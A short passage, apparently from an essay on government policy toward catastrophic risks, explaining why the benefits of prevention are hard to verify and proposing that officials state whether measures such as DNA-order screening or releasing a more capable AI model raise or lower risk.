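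Officials also could not check their answer afterwards. If a policy halved the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. Such a decade would therefore be almost as likely even if the policy had done nothing. Leigh thinks governments neglect prevention partly because voters can see a rescue but not a disaster that was prevented.

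The test is still useful when it is clear whether a measure raises or lowers the risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder and does little to help an attacker, and cutting carbon emissions lowers the chance of extreme warming. A government can compare how much protection such measures provide for the same money without knowing the total risk. For the release of a more capable AI model, officials could at least be required to state whether they think it raises or lowers the risk and why, as they often must for jobs or emissions. An outside reviewer could then challenge their reasons and revisit them after the next incident.
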